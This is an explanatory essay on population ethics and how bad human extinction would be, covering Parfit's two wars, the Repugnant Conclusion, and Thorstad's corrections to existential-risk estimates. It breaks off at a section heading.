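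If only deaths count, most people are right that going from peace to the 99 percent war is worse than going from that war to extinction. In a world of eight billion, the 99 percent war kills 7.92 billion people, and killing the survivors as well adds only 80 million. But the survivors could have descendants, and Parfit pointed out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. At 100 million births a year, 100 quadrillion people could live in that time. If the loss of each of these lives counted for even a thousandth as much as a death, losing them all would be more than 12,000 times as bad as the deaths in the 99 percent war. This assumes that the survivors would recover. If they slowly died out, the 99 percent war would also prevent nearly all of these future lives.

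Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him that extinction would be extremely bad. Classical utilitarians would object to the loss of future happiness. People who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, and care more about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, could object because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie ahead. Parfit compared the whole possible history of civilisation to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed.

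The size of the loss also depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) discusses a young person who absentmindedly steps in front of a bus and dies. To judge what she lost, it makes more sense to imagine that there was no crash than to imagine that the crash left her with injuries that killed her a few weeks later, which would imply that she lost only those weeks. Similarly, we should compare extinction with a history in which its cause was absent, as far as we can imagine one.

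The 2025 paper *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* names the main positions. "Equivalence views" hold that extinction is bad only because of how it happens, for example because people die in pain. "Further-loss views" like Parfit's add the loss of what would have come later. "Pro-extinctionist views" hold that a world without people would be better.

### What theories of population say

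A population axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, exist. To see how these theories differ, it helps to leave death out of the example. Suppose ten billion people each have a lifetime welfare of 50, where zero marks the point below which a life is not worth living. If they have children, 9.9 billion of the children will also have 50, but 100 million will have miserable lives at −50. If they have none, humanity will end peacefully, and the decision will cost the parents nothing. Ignoring everyone else who ever lives, the theories give these verdicts:

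| Theory | What the children add | Peaceful extinction is |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 490 billion units of welfare | Worse |
| Average view | A fall in the average from 50 to 49.5 | Better |
| Critical-level view, with the level at 10 | 390 billion units above the critical level | Worse |
| Strict person-affecting view | Nothing that affects the parents | Not worse |
| Asymmetry, with values simply added up | Zero for the happy lives, −5 billion for the miserable ones | Better |
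| Negative utilitarianism | 5 billion units of suffering | Better |

On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more total welfare, so every additional good life improves the world by the same amount, however many people already exist. This gives Parfit's claim its most direct support, but only if future lives are good on balance. In a later book, Parfit wrote that our descendants might make the future very good, which Mogensen remarks is far weaker than saying that they will.

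The total view also has to count animals. Mogensen cites a study that found that the numbers of land vertebrates fell by an average of 28 percent over forty years. If wild animals have lives worth living, humanity's survival may prevent a great deal of animal wellbeing. If their lives are mostly bad, it may prevent a great deal of suffering. Mogensen does not try to calculate the balance.

The average view ranks outcomes by average welfare. Suppose the 100 billion people born so far had an average welfare of 40, and the next 900 billion would have an average of 39. Those future lives would all be well worth living, but they would lower the average over all of history to 39.1, so the view implies that it would be better if humanity ended now. It also implies that adding terrible lives can be an improvement. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, an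 article based on a podcast interview, gives the example of a single person in unbearable agony. Adding a billion people in very slightly milder agony would raise the average.

Some philosophers prefer "variable value" theories, which resemble the total view when the population is small and the average view when it is large. Under both these theories and the average view, the value of humanity's future can depend on lives we cannot affect. Most creatures with feelings so far have been wild animals, and Mogensen thinks their average welfare may well be negative. If so, adding human lives that are bad, but less bad than that average, could improve the world. The welfare of any creatures on distant planets would matter too.

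Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up the total. If the critical level is 10, a life at 30 adds 20, and a life at 8 subtracts 2 even though it is worth living. One motive for these views is to favour a long life over two shorter ones with the same total welfare. With a critical level of 2, one life at 10 adds 8, while two lives half as long at 5 each add only 6. But these views can also rank adding miserable lives above adding lives worth living. With the level at 10, adding 1,000 people at 8 makes the world worse by 2,000, while adding ten people at −50 makes it worse by only 600. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion. The verdict on extinction depends on the critical level. In the example of the ten billion parents, it reverses once the level rises above 49.

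People who care most about human achievement might not want history to last as long as possible either. Mogensen suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's film career would arguably have been a greater achievement if he had retired in 1980, after *The Godfather* and *Apocalypse Now*. If the value of human achievement works like an average, as it seems to in this example, a long and comfortable decline could make our history worse.

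### Person-affecting views and the non-identity problem

In a 1967 article, the philosopher Jan Narveson argued that utilitarians have a duty to make people happy but no duty to produce more happy people. His argument is one source of the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On this view, a war that killed everyone would be terrible because of the harm to its victims, but preventing later generations would not make it worse. The larger difference in Parfit's comparison would therefore be between peace and the war that kills 99 percent of people.

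If everyone freely chose to have no children, this would be worse for nobody. Parfit (2017) calls principles that imply the outcome would therefore not be bad "deeply mistaken", but concedes that the mistake is not obvious, since people can wonder how an outcome could be bad without being bad for anybody.

The main difficulty for these views is the non-identity problem. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, an early discussion of the problem, describes a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later, the tank leaks and kills or injures thousands. The same people would have been born if he had checked it, so his laziness was worse for them.

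Suppose that a whole country adopts a cheap but risky energy policy. The policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive children. A couple who conceive a month later will have a different child, and after a few centuries everyone alive may be someone who would not have existed under a safer policy. If a leak then kills thousands of people whose lives were worth living, the policy was not worse for them, because without it they would never have lived. Someone who holds a strict person-affecting view therefore seems unable to say what was wrong with the policy.

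Parfit was sure there was a moral objection to such a policy, but he never found a principle that explained it satisfactorily. He even suggested hiding the problem from officials who decide on nuclear energy, because they would be more likely to decide correctly if they falsely believed that the policy would harm the people killed.

A natural way to repair the person-affecting view is to compare how well off future people would be, whoever they are. If one policy leads to a billion people with a welfare level of 60 and another leads to a billion different people with a level of 40, the second outcome is worse. But if it doesn't matter who the people are, it is harder to explain why having no people instead of happy people would be no loss. A defender of the view can limit the comparison to cases in which the same number of people will exist either way. This limited principle is consistent,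 but it doesn't apply to extinction, which changes how many people will exist.

Another reply is that the risky policy can be wrong even though it is worse for nobody. For example, it may be wrong to create people knowing that our own choices will violate their rights. On this view the leak is wrong, but there need not be any duty to create people. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, rejects Parfit's move towards impersonal principles and would base concern for the future on a commitment to humanity's future as a vast shared project. People can damage such a project without making any particular person worse off, and letting humanity die out would certainly damage it.

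One could also say that existence can itself benefit a person. The policy would then have benefited the people killed by the leak, but a safer policy would have given greater benefits to others. This approach leads back towards Parfit's conclusion, because extinction would prevent enormous benefits.

### The Asymmetry

A strict person-affecting view also makes it hard to explain why creating a miserable life is bad. If a couple know that any child they have will suffer constantly, having the child may be no worse for anyone who will exist anyway. Most people think the suffering is a strong reason not to have the child, yet they feel no similar duty to have a child who would be happy. The procreation Asymmetry combines these judgements into the claim that adding a life not worth living makes an outcome worse, while adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse.

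The philosopher Nils Holtug argued that the Asymmetry favours extinction. Some future people are bound to be miserable, and their misery would count against having another generation while everybody else's happiness counted for nothing. Mogensen replies that this argument relies on the assumption that combining something bad with something neutral always gives a bad result. He thinks that people who accept the Asymmetry have strong reasons to reject that assumption, and shows why with an example from the philosopher John Broome:

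| Outcome | First person's welfare | Second person's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5 | Does not exist |
| Unequal | 5 | 1 |
| Equal | 4 | 4 |

By the Asymmetry, Unequal is not worse than Alone, since it only adds a life worth living. Equal is better than Unequal, because the same two people share a larger total equally. So Equal is not worse than Alone. But the first person is worse off in Equal than in Alone, which is bad, and the added good life has cancelled this loss even though it is supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" and regards it as a reason to count good lives as valuable. Others keep the Asymmetry and accept the greediness.

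If neutrality is greedy, happy lives can also offset miserable ones. The example again starts with one person at 5. By the Asymmetry, adding two people at 1 each does not make the world worse. Changing their welfare to −1 and 5 would then be an improvement, since one gains more than the other loses. The final outcome is therefore not worse than the original, although it contains an additional miserable life. So Holtug's argument fails, and so does the earlier table's verdict that the Asymmetry makes peaceful extinction better.

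Greediness can cancel good things as well. Suppose that adding a second person with well-being of 1 also raises the first person's well-being from 5 to 6. This outcome is worse than one in which both people have 5. But according to the Asymmetry, both having 5 is not better than the first person existing alone at 5. So the first person's gain cannot make the world better overall. Mogensen points out that even if humanity's survival would be valuable for some other reason, the neutrality of all the additional lives might cancel that value too. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry may therefore be unable to call extinction either better or worse than survival.

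### Views that favour extinction

Negative utilitarianism ranks outcomes only by how much suffering they contain. It is usually traced to Karl Popper's remark that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, although Popper later rejected this reading. In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that the view implies we should use a weapon that kills everyone instantly and painlessly, because each victim would otherwise have suffered at least a little. The objection needs qualifying, because if only humans disappeared, wild animals would go on suffering and nobody would be left to help them. On this view, ending all life that can suffer would be an improvement, but human extinction would be one only if it reduced suffering overall.

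Few philosophers now accept negative utilitarianism, but some popular theories give suffering extra weight. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so on their view a life at −50 does more harm than a life at 50 does good. They can still think extinction is bad, but only if the future would be happier than the total view requires.

Concern for equality could also count against having more people. If one person has a welfare of 10 and another has 20, there is one gap of 10. Adding 998 more people at 20 creates 999 gaps that total 9,990, so if the badness of inequality is the sum of the gaps, it has become much worse. However, the Gini coefficient, which also takes account of population size and average welfare, falls from 0.17 to 0.0005. Whether more births make inequality worse therefore depends on how one measures it. Most egalitarians also think other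 values can outweigh equality.

In a 2006 book, David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On this view, the pain in a life is a disadvantage compared with never existing, but the pleasures are no advantage. Since every life contains some pain, Benatar concludes that being born is always a harm and that it would be better if there were no more conscious life. His argument is about starting lives and does not recommend killing anyone.

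Mogensen argues that Benatar's claims about pleasure and pain don't establish his conclusion, even if we grant them. Benatar accepts that a life with a mild pleasure of 1 in each half and no pain is no worse than never existing. A life with a pleasure of 5 in the first half and a pain of −1 in the second seems better for the person than that mildly pleasant life, so it cannot be worse than never existing either. To avoid this result, Benatar would have to deny that pain at one time can ever be worth bearing for greater happiness at another.

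Separately from his argument about absent pleasures, Benatar thinks that most lives are much worse than people realise. In an international survey that Mogensen cites, about 84 percent of people described themselves as very happy or quite happy, but Benatar thinks such reports are exaggerated. If he were right about how bad most lives are, even the total view might favour extinction.

### The Mere Addition Paradox

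The total view avoids the puzzles about neutrality, but it implies what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. For example, ten billion people with 100 units of welfare each have a trillion units in total. A trillion people with 1 unit each have the same total, so on this view adding one more person with 1 unit would make the larger population better.

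It might seem that we could avoid the conclusion by rejecting the total view, but Parfit showed that other plausible assumptions lead to it as well. Compare these populations:

| Population | People and their welfare | Total (billions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 100 and 10 billion at 20 | 1,200 | 60 |
| B | 20 billion at 70 | 1,400 | 70 |

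A+ contains the same people as A, just as well off, and another ten billion people with lives worth living. The additional people are worse off, but we can suppose the two groups live on separate continents and neither harms the other. *The Repugnant Conclusion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the intuition that adding worthwhile lives cannot make an outcome worse. So A+ seems at least as good as A. B has as many people as A+, with higher total and average welfare and complete equality, so B seems better than A+. Together, these judgments imply that B is better than A.

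We can now repeat the steps by adding 20 billion people at 14 to B and then levelling everyone to 49, which gives 40 billion people. Each round doubles the population and multiplies its welfare by 0.7. After 13 rounds, there are about 82 trillion people with welfare just below 1. Parfit described such lives as containing nothing but "muzak and potatoes".

We can also reach the conclusion in a single round by adding two trillion people at 0.5 to A and then levelling everyone to 1. Levelling raises the total from 2,000 billion to 2,010 billion, so the same reasoning favours the final population.

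Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, sets out the paradox as four claims that cannot all be true:

- Adding lives worth living does not make an outcome worse.
- Of two populations of the same size, the one with higher average welfare and more equality is better.
- "Better than" is transitive: if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
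- Ten billion people with excellent lives are better than any number of people with lives barely worth living.

The average view and critical-level views reject the claim about adding lives, but they have the problems already described. Even then, the average view doesn't entirely avoid repugnant conclusions. Spears and Budolfson argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that every candidate theory implies some repugnant conclusion once we look at more cases. For example, suppose 1,000 people already live in misery at −100. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average to about −98, but adding 1,000 people at 1 raises it to −49.5. The average view therefore prefers adding the lives that are barely worth living.

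Another response is to deny that any quantity of small pleasures can equal the best things in life. Mogensen describes a version of the total view that ranks outcomes by their total of higher goods, such as creativity and understanding, and counts lower pleasures only to break ties. On this view, ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of lives with only lower pleasures. But a tiny amount of a higher good would also outweigh any amount of lower pleasure, which is hard to believe.

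Some arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion may be invalid. In *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, Broome (2025) criticises one that proceeds by many small steps from the weak premise that, for every population, a larger one with slightly lower welfare would be better. The steps might keep shrinking, so that welfare falls from 100 to 90, 85, 82.5 and so on but never goes below 80. This objection does not apply to the example with populations A and B, because welfare there falls by the same proportion at every step.

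### What the impossibility theorems prove

Arrhenius and others have proved a series of impossibility theorems that rule out, for certain sets of conditions, any theory that avoids all these results, including theories nobody has thought of yet. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* summarises the theorems as showing that no theory can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, or even worse conclusions, without violating some condition that seems very convincing.

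The theorems work in the same way as the Mere Addition Paradox but start from weaker assumptions, which are harder to reject. For example, a theorem can replace the assumption that adding good lives never makes the world worse with the weaker assumption that adding people with good lives is never worse than adding some sufficiently large number of people in torment. Another typical assumption is that one population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other. Arrhenius shows that a handful of such conditions contradict one another, so no possible ranking of populations, including any not yet proposed, can satisfy them all.

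The theorems do not show which condition is false or that extinction is neutral. Nor do they show that every theory is equally bad, since some conditions may be much easier to give up than others. According to Hear This Idea, Arrhenius concluded after 400 pages of formal argument that the only way to avoid the contradiction was to stop believing in objective ethical truths. That response is extreme, because intuitions about populations of trillions may be unreliable.

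Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), a group of 29 philosophers and economists, recommended a less drastic response in *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* They agreed, for different reasons, that a theory need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion to be adequate. Some think the conclusion is true, some are unsure but would not be troubled by it, and others think it makes no sense. The group adds that population ethics "is not simply an academic exercise" and should not give undue attention to one consideration.

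This statement removes an automatic objection to the total view, and so to the simplest argument for Parfit's claim about extinction. But it is a recommendation about method and gives no new evidence that the total view is correct. Many philosophers still find the Repugnant Conclusion unacceptable, and Mogensen notes that something like it could arise in practice. If humans displace a much larger number of wild animals whose lives are barely worth living, we may have to compare a smaller, happier population with a larger one.

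Someone can reject the total view and still think that the loss of future people matters. They might hold, for example, that adding good lives has value only up to some limit, or only if those lives are very good. Like everyone else, they would then have to explain how their view handles the difficult cases.

### Reasons that do not count future welfare

Some arguments that extinction is bad do not require any view about the value of additional happy lives. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines that you will live a normal lifespan but know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. The asteroid will kill nobody you love while you are alive. Scheffler still expects that most people would be horrified and lose interest in much of what they were doing. Cancer research, political reform and many kinds of scholarship seem to make sense only if somebody will continue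 or benefit from them.

To separate this from grief for people who would die young, Scheffler also considers a world in which everyone has become infertile. No one dies early, but he thinks the last generation would still find many of its activities pointless. If so, much of the value in our own lives depends on people who do not yet exist.

Scheffler's argument gives people now alive a reason to want successors, and a person-affecting view can accept it. However, an extinction that came without warning would cause none of the despair he describes. Scheffler can answer that people's projects would still have failed, even if nobody knew it, but that reply doesn't apply to activities that achieve their purpose in an afternoon. It is also unclear how far into the future the reason extends. A researcher may need successors for a century or two, but her work would hardly become pointless because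 humanity ended a million years later.

Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that extinction is bad beyond the deaths it causes because humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake. This value comes from humanity's unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. The right response to something with such value includes caring that it continues to exist. This explains why many people want humanity to last but don't want the Earth to hold as many people as possible. It also distinguishes Parfit's two wars without counting anyone who might have been born, since humanity survives the war that kills 99 percent of people but not the one that kills everyone.

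Mogensen doubts that humanity's final value is enough to make extinction worse overall. If additional lives are greedily neutral, they could cancel that value along with everything else. One can also question whether humanity deserves to be preserved. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust, the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. And if species and ecosystems also have final value, someone who wants to preserve valuable things has to take into account the many species that humans are wiping out. Frick's supporters could reply that terrible acts by some people do not remove the value of human capacities, and that humans can choose to protect other species.

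The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns asks when it would be wrong to cause extinction, rather than how bad extinction would be. She uses contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She considers four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two, because only people who exist at some time can have complaints. Total war would therefore gravely wrong its victims, but if everyone freely decided to have no children and nobody suffered as a result, the decision would wrong nobody.

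In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object that both Finneron-Burns and Frick dismiss merely possible people too quickly. They argue that possible people may have claims to exist. If so, the fact that extinction would deny many people lives worth living could count against causing it. But it is hard to say who has an unmet claim to exist, since the possible person never lives. With a broken promise, we can at least identify the person it was made to.

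There may also be duties to the dead. Hear This Idea quotes Edmund Burke's description of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born. Earlier generations built institutions and began projects trusting that others would continue them, and allowing extinction would betray that trust. The strength of this duty depends on whether we can wrong people after they die, and on whether those people were entitled to bind their descendants.

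The word "humanity" needs care in all these arguments because philosophers use it in many different ways, as Finneron-Burns (2024) observes in *‘Humanity’*. If what matters is our intellectual and moral capacities, a successor species that kept them might preserve everything of value. But *Homo sapiens* could survive for a million years and still lose what matters, if that is the continuation of particular traditions. It makes little difference to Finneron-Burns's contractualist argument whether the species, its capacities or its traditions come to an end, because that argument depends on what happens to the people alive at the time.

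## What moral disagreement does to the value of reducing risk

Suppose a government programme would lower the probability of human extinction this century from 20 to 19 percent. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the programme saves 80 million lives on average. Bostrom estimated in 2013 that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If they all count equally, the programme saves 10¹⁴ lives on average, more than a million times as many.

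Other moral views value the programme differently. Suppose the 100 billion people born so far had an average welfare of 40 and future people would have 50. On a critical-level view with the level at 10, each future life adds 40 instead of 50, a minor difference when so many lives are at stake. With the level at 55, saving humanity would make the world worse. On the average view, survival raises the all-time average by almost 10, so the programme raises the expected average by about 0.1, and whether 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁶ people are still to come makes almost no difference. If Frick is right that humanity has value for its own sake, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point preserves 1 percent of that value on average, but nobody can convert this into a number of lives.

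### Estimates of future lives

Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time, each for 100 years, and that the planet stays habitable for a billion years. On these assumptions, according to his 2013 article, cutting the risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. His page for the Future of Humanity Institute also gives much larger figures. If biological humans settled the parts of the universe they could reach, their lives could total at least 10³⁴ years. If most future minds ran on computers, the total would be at least 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Even if the last figure has only a 1 percent chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would save 10³⁰ lives on average.

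Bostrom drew a rule of thumb from this, which he calls maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He says the rule is not absolute, because people have other moral aims. He also suggests that if someone saved a billion lives, the effect on existential risk, for better or worse, would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves.

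### Thorstad's simple model

These figures show how many people there could be if humanity survived for as long as its surroundings allowed. *High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, examines what happens without that assumption. He starts with a model of Toby Ord's in which every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, the next one as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

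v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20 percent, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks unchanged. The probability of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity does survive it, this century and all later ones are together worth v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + …, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore:

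fr × v/r = fv

The risk level r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk is high or low. Halving a risk of 20 percent adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, while halving a risk of 2 percent adds one point to the chance of a future worth 50 centuries. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century.

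This is awkward for people who think that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is therefore astronomically important. If we measure the reduction in percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting the risk from 20 to 19 percent is worth 0.01/0.2, or a twentieth of a century. With Bostrom's billion people a century, that is 50 million lives instead of 10¹⁴. It is also fewer than the 80 million present lives, because Bostrom assumed a smaller population than today's.

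Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the same correction to several published estimates:

| Scenario | Lives per century | Centuries | Lives if nothing goes wrong | Expected lives at 20% risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10⁹ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁹ |
| Earth (MacAskill) | 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Solar system (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁹ | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
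| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10²⁵ | 10¹¹ | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ |

The last two expected totals are still enormous, but they assume that humanity fills the solar system or the galaxy from the start. If the population grows gradually, most of those lives come after centuries of danger. *High risk, low reward* calculates what it is worth to cut this century's risk by a tenth if later centuries are more valuable than this one:

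| Value of the Nth century | At 20% risk per century | At 0.2% risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| N × v | 0.5v | 50v |
| N² × v | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| N³ × v | 60.5v | 75 million v |

Growth with the cube of time could describe people spreading through space in every direction. It makes prevention astronomically valuable if the risk is low, but much less so if the risk is high. Exponential growth could outpace any constant risk and make the sum infinite, but Thorstad considers such growth implausible. If income per person kept growing at 2.1 percent a year, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

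### A temporary period of danger

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Carl Sagan, the astronomer, described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, counting this one, and then drops permanently to a lower level s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth:

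fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The part before the plus sign covers the dangerous centuries and is never more than v. The rest is the added chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, which can be huge if s is tiny. But N must also be small, because humanity has to survive the other dangerous centuries too. With Bostrom's billion people a century, the programme that cuts the risk from 20 to 19 percent is worth:

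| Risk per century, counting this one | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 20% for ever | 50 million |
| 20% for 50 centuries, then 0.01% | 52 million |
| 20% for 10 centuries, then 0.01% | 13 billion |
| 20% for 2 centuries, then 0.1% | 8 billion |
| 20% for 2 centuries, then 0.01% | 80 billion |
| 20% for 2 centuries, then none for a billion years | 80 trillion |

The figure in the bottom row is almost back to the original 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to put great effort into surviving. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

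Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the danger to end soon. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser and more united. But even complete unity would give the government of a country with 5 percent of the world's population only 20 times as many people to protect, and India and China each have more than 15 percent already. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument, which Thorstad considers one of the best, is that as people grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. However, the risk in this model comes from consumption, whereas most people who think the risk is high blame new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the cost to others. Settling other planets would protect humanity from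 asteroids, but Ord puts the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6 and the risk from all natural causes at only 1 in 10,000. A spacecraft could also carry an engineered pathogen to a colony. Thorstad leaves aside the idea that advanced artificial intelligence could end the danger by placing civilisation under a single controller.

A commenter on the forum post *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objected that a constant risk of even 0.01 percent a century leaves practically no chance of surviving for ten billion years, and found this absurd. The objection shows how strong the assumption of constant risk is, though it doesn't prove the assumption wrong. If the risk started at 20 percent and halved every century, humanity would have about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to more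 complicated patterns of risk for this reason.

We could also be wrong about how the risk will change over time. Someone might be 99 percent sure that it will stay at 20 percent forever, but see a 1 percent chance that it will vanish after two centuries. The one-point cut would then save 800 billion lives on average, nearly all of them because of that 1 percent chance. A person can conclude that prevention has only modest value if they are almost certain that no long, safe future is possible, and Thorstad's doubts do not justify that much confidence.

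### Other corrections to the arithmetic

Thorstad also argues that a cut of one millionth of a percentage point is not small when it refers to the cumulative risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long, the average risk per century has to be below about 1.8 in a million. Starting from 20 percent per century, the risk would have to fall by a factor of more than 100,000, mostly in centuries we can hardly influence.

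Another correction accounts for the dangers that a programme leaves in place. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would lower biological extinction risk by 1 percent of its existing level. They assumed that, without extinction, ten billion people would live on Earth at a time for a million years. One version of their model gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If all existential risks together come to 20 percent a century, the people saved from a pandemic will probably not have a million years of descendants, so Thorstad raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. If, in addition, the programme lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. Governments often pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so the programme might still be worthwhile, but Thorstad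 estimates that the best global health charities save one for about $100. If the total risk is only 1 percent a century, allowing for the other dangers leaves the original $18 to $50 unchanged.

Thorstad's remaining correction is about birth rates. Estimates such as 10¹⁶ assume a large, stable population, but women in most rich countries have fewer than two children on average. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. A one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk would save at most about 300 million lives. Wars and famines that stop short of extinction would matter more by comparison.

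Some people expect groups that have many children to reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that birth rates in those groups are also falling quickly, and that children do not always copy their parents. But the projection assumes that current behaviour will continue for many centuries, and a population that never stopped shrinking would eventually die out. A 1 percent chance of a recovery that led to 10¹⁶ lives would again add far more lives to the expected total than the projection does.

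If humans settle space, the value of reducing extinction risk also depends on birth rates and travel times. Christian Tarsney compared two ways of spending a million dollars, one that adds 10,000 healthy years of life now and one that slightly raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. If humans then spread out at a tenth of the speed of light, raising the chance of survival is better when the yearly extinction risk is below 0.0135 percent. Thorstad assumes that settlers take 1,000 years to fill a planet before moving on, which lowers the threshold to about 0.00145 percent.

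### Acting without settling the ethics

A government has to act before philosophers agree, but it may not always need their agreement, because different theories sometimes support the same choice. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, point out that even the average view may favour humanity's survival, because lives have improved over the centuries and further generations at today's standard would raise the all-time average.

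When the theories conflict, a person could follow the one she thinks most likely. But if her credence in that theory is only 10 percent, she may choose an option she is 90 percent sure is much worse than an alternative. Greaves and Ord prefer to rank options by expected moral value, which means multiplying the value each theory gives an option by one's credence in that theory and adding the results.

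Suppose the government can either fund the one-point cut or save 100 million people from certain death. If only present people count, saving the 100 million is better by 20 million lives. On the total view, the cut is better by about 10¹⁴ lives, ignoring any effect on later births of saving the 100 million. With a credence of 99 percent in the view that only present people count and 1 percent in the total view, the difference in expected moral value is:

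0.99 × (−20 million) + 0.01 × 10¹⁴ = about 10¹² lives in favour of the cut

This would reverse only if the official's credence in the total view were below about 1 in 5 million. The total view dominates because the stakes it assigns grow with the number of future people, while the stakes on the other view stay fixed at eight billion. Greaves and Ord show that, for a wide range of theories, the total view prevails in cases like this if the possible population is large enough, however low one's credence in it. They think real populations may well be large enough.

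The argument has important exceptions. A critical-level view can dominate instead, and with a high enough critical level it would imply that extinction is better than survival. Rozendal (2019) notes in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* that asymmetric views are also unbounded. If one future life in 100 is miserable, 10¹⁶ lives include 10¹⁴ miserable ones, so the stakes also grow with population under a theory that counts only suffering. Greaves and Ord leave out theories that cannot rank every pair of outcomes, so their result does not cover people who accept the Asymmetry and say that extinction is neither better nor worse than survival.

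It is also unclear how to put different theories on one scale. Greaves and Ord compare four people with a welfare of 50 each and sixteen people with 25 each. On the average view, the smaller group is better by 25, and on the total view, the larger one is better by 200. With a credence of one half in each view, the larger group seems better by 87.5 in expectation. But the average view only determines how outcomes rank and how many times larger one difference in value is than another. Multiplying all its values by a million would change neither of these, but it would make the smaller group far better in expectation.

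There seems to be a natural way to compare the total view with the view that only present people count, because they appear to agree about what a unit of welfare is worth and disagree only about whose welfare matters. The total and average views are harder to compare, because giving one person another unit of welfare adds 1 to the total but only 1/N to the average, where N is the number of people who ever live. We could multiply the average by N to make the theories agree on the value of that unit, but we would have to choose N. If N is the 100 billion people born so far, raising the average from 40 to 50 is worth 10¹² units, far less than the 5 × 10¹⁷ units that 10¹⁶ people with a welfare of 50 add on the total view. If N is 10¹⁶, the same increase is worth 10¹⁷ units, and the total view no longer outweighs the average view for someone with a high credence in the average view.

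Greaves and Ord reject the claim that such comparisons are impossible, because the method depends on them. They also have "some sympathy" with readers who see the dominance of the total view as a reason to reject the method.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

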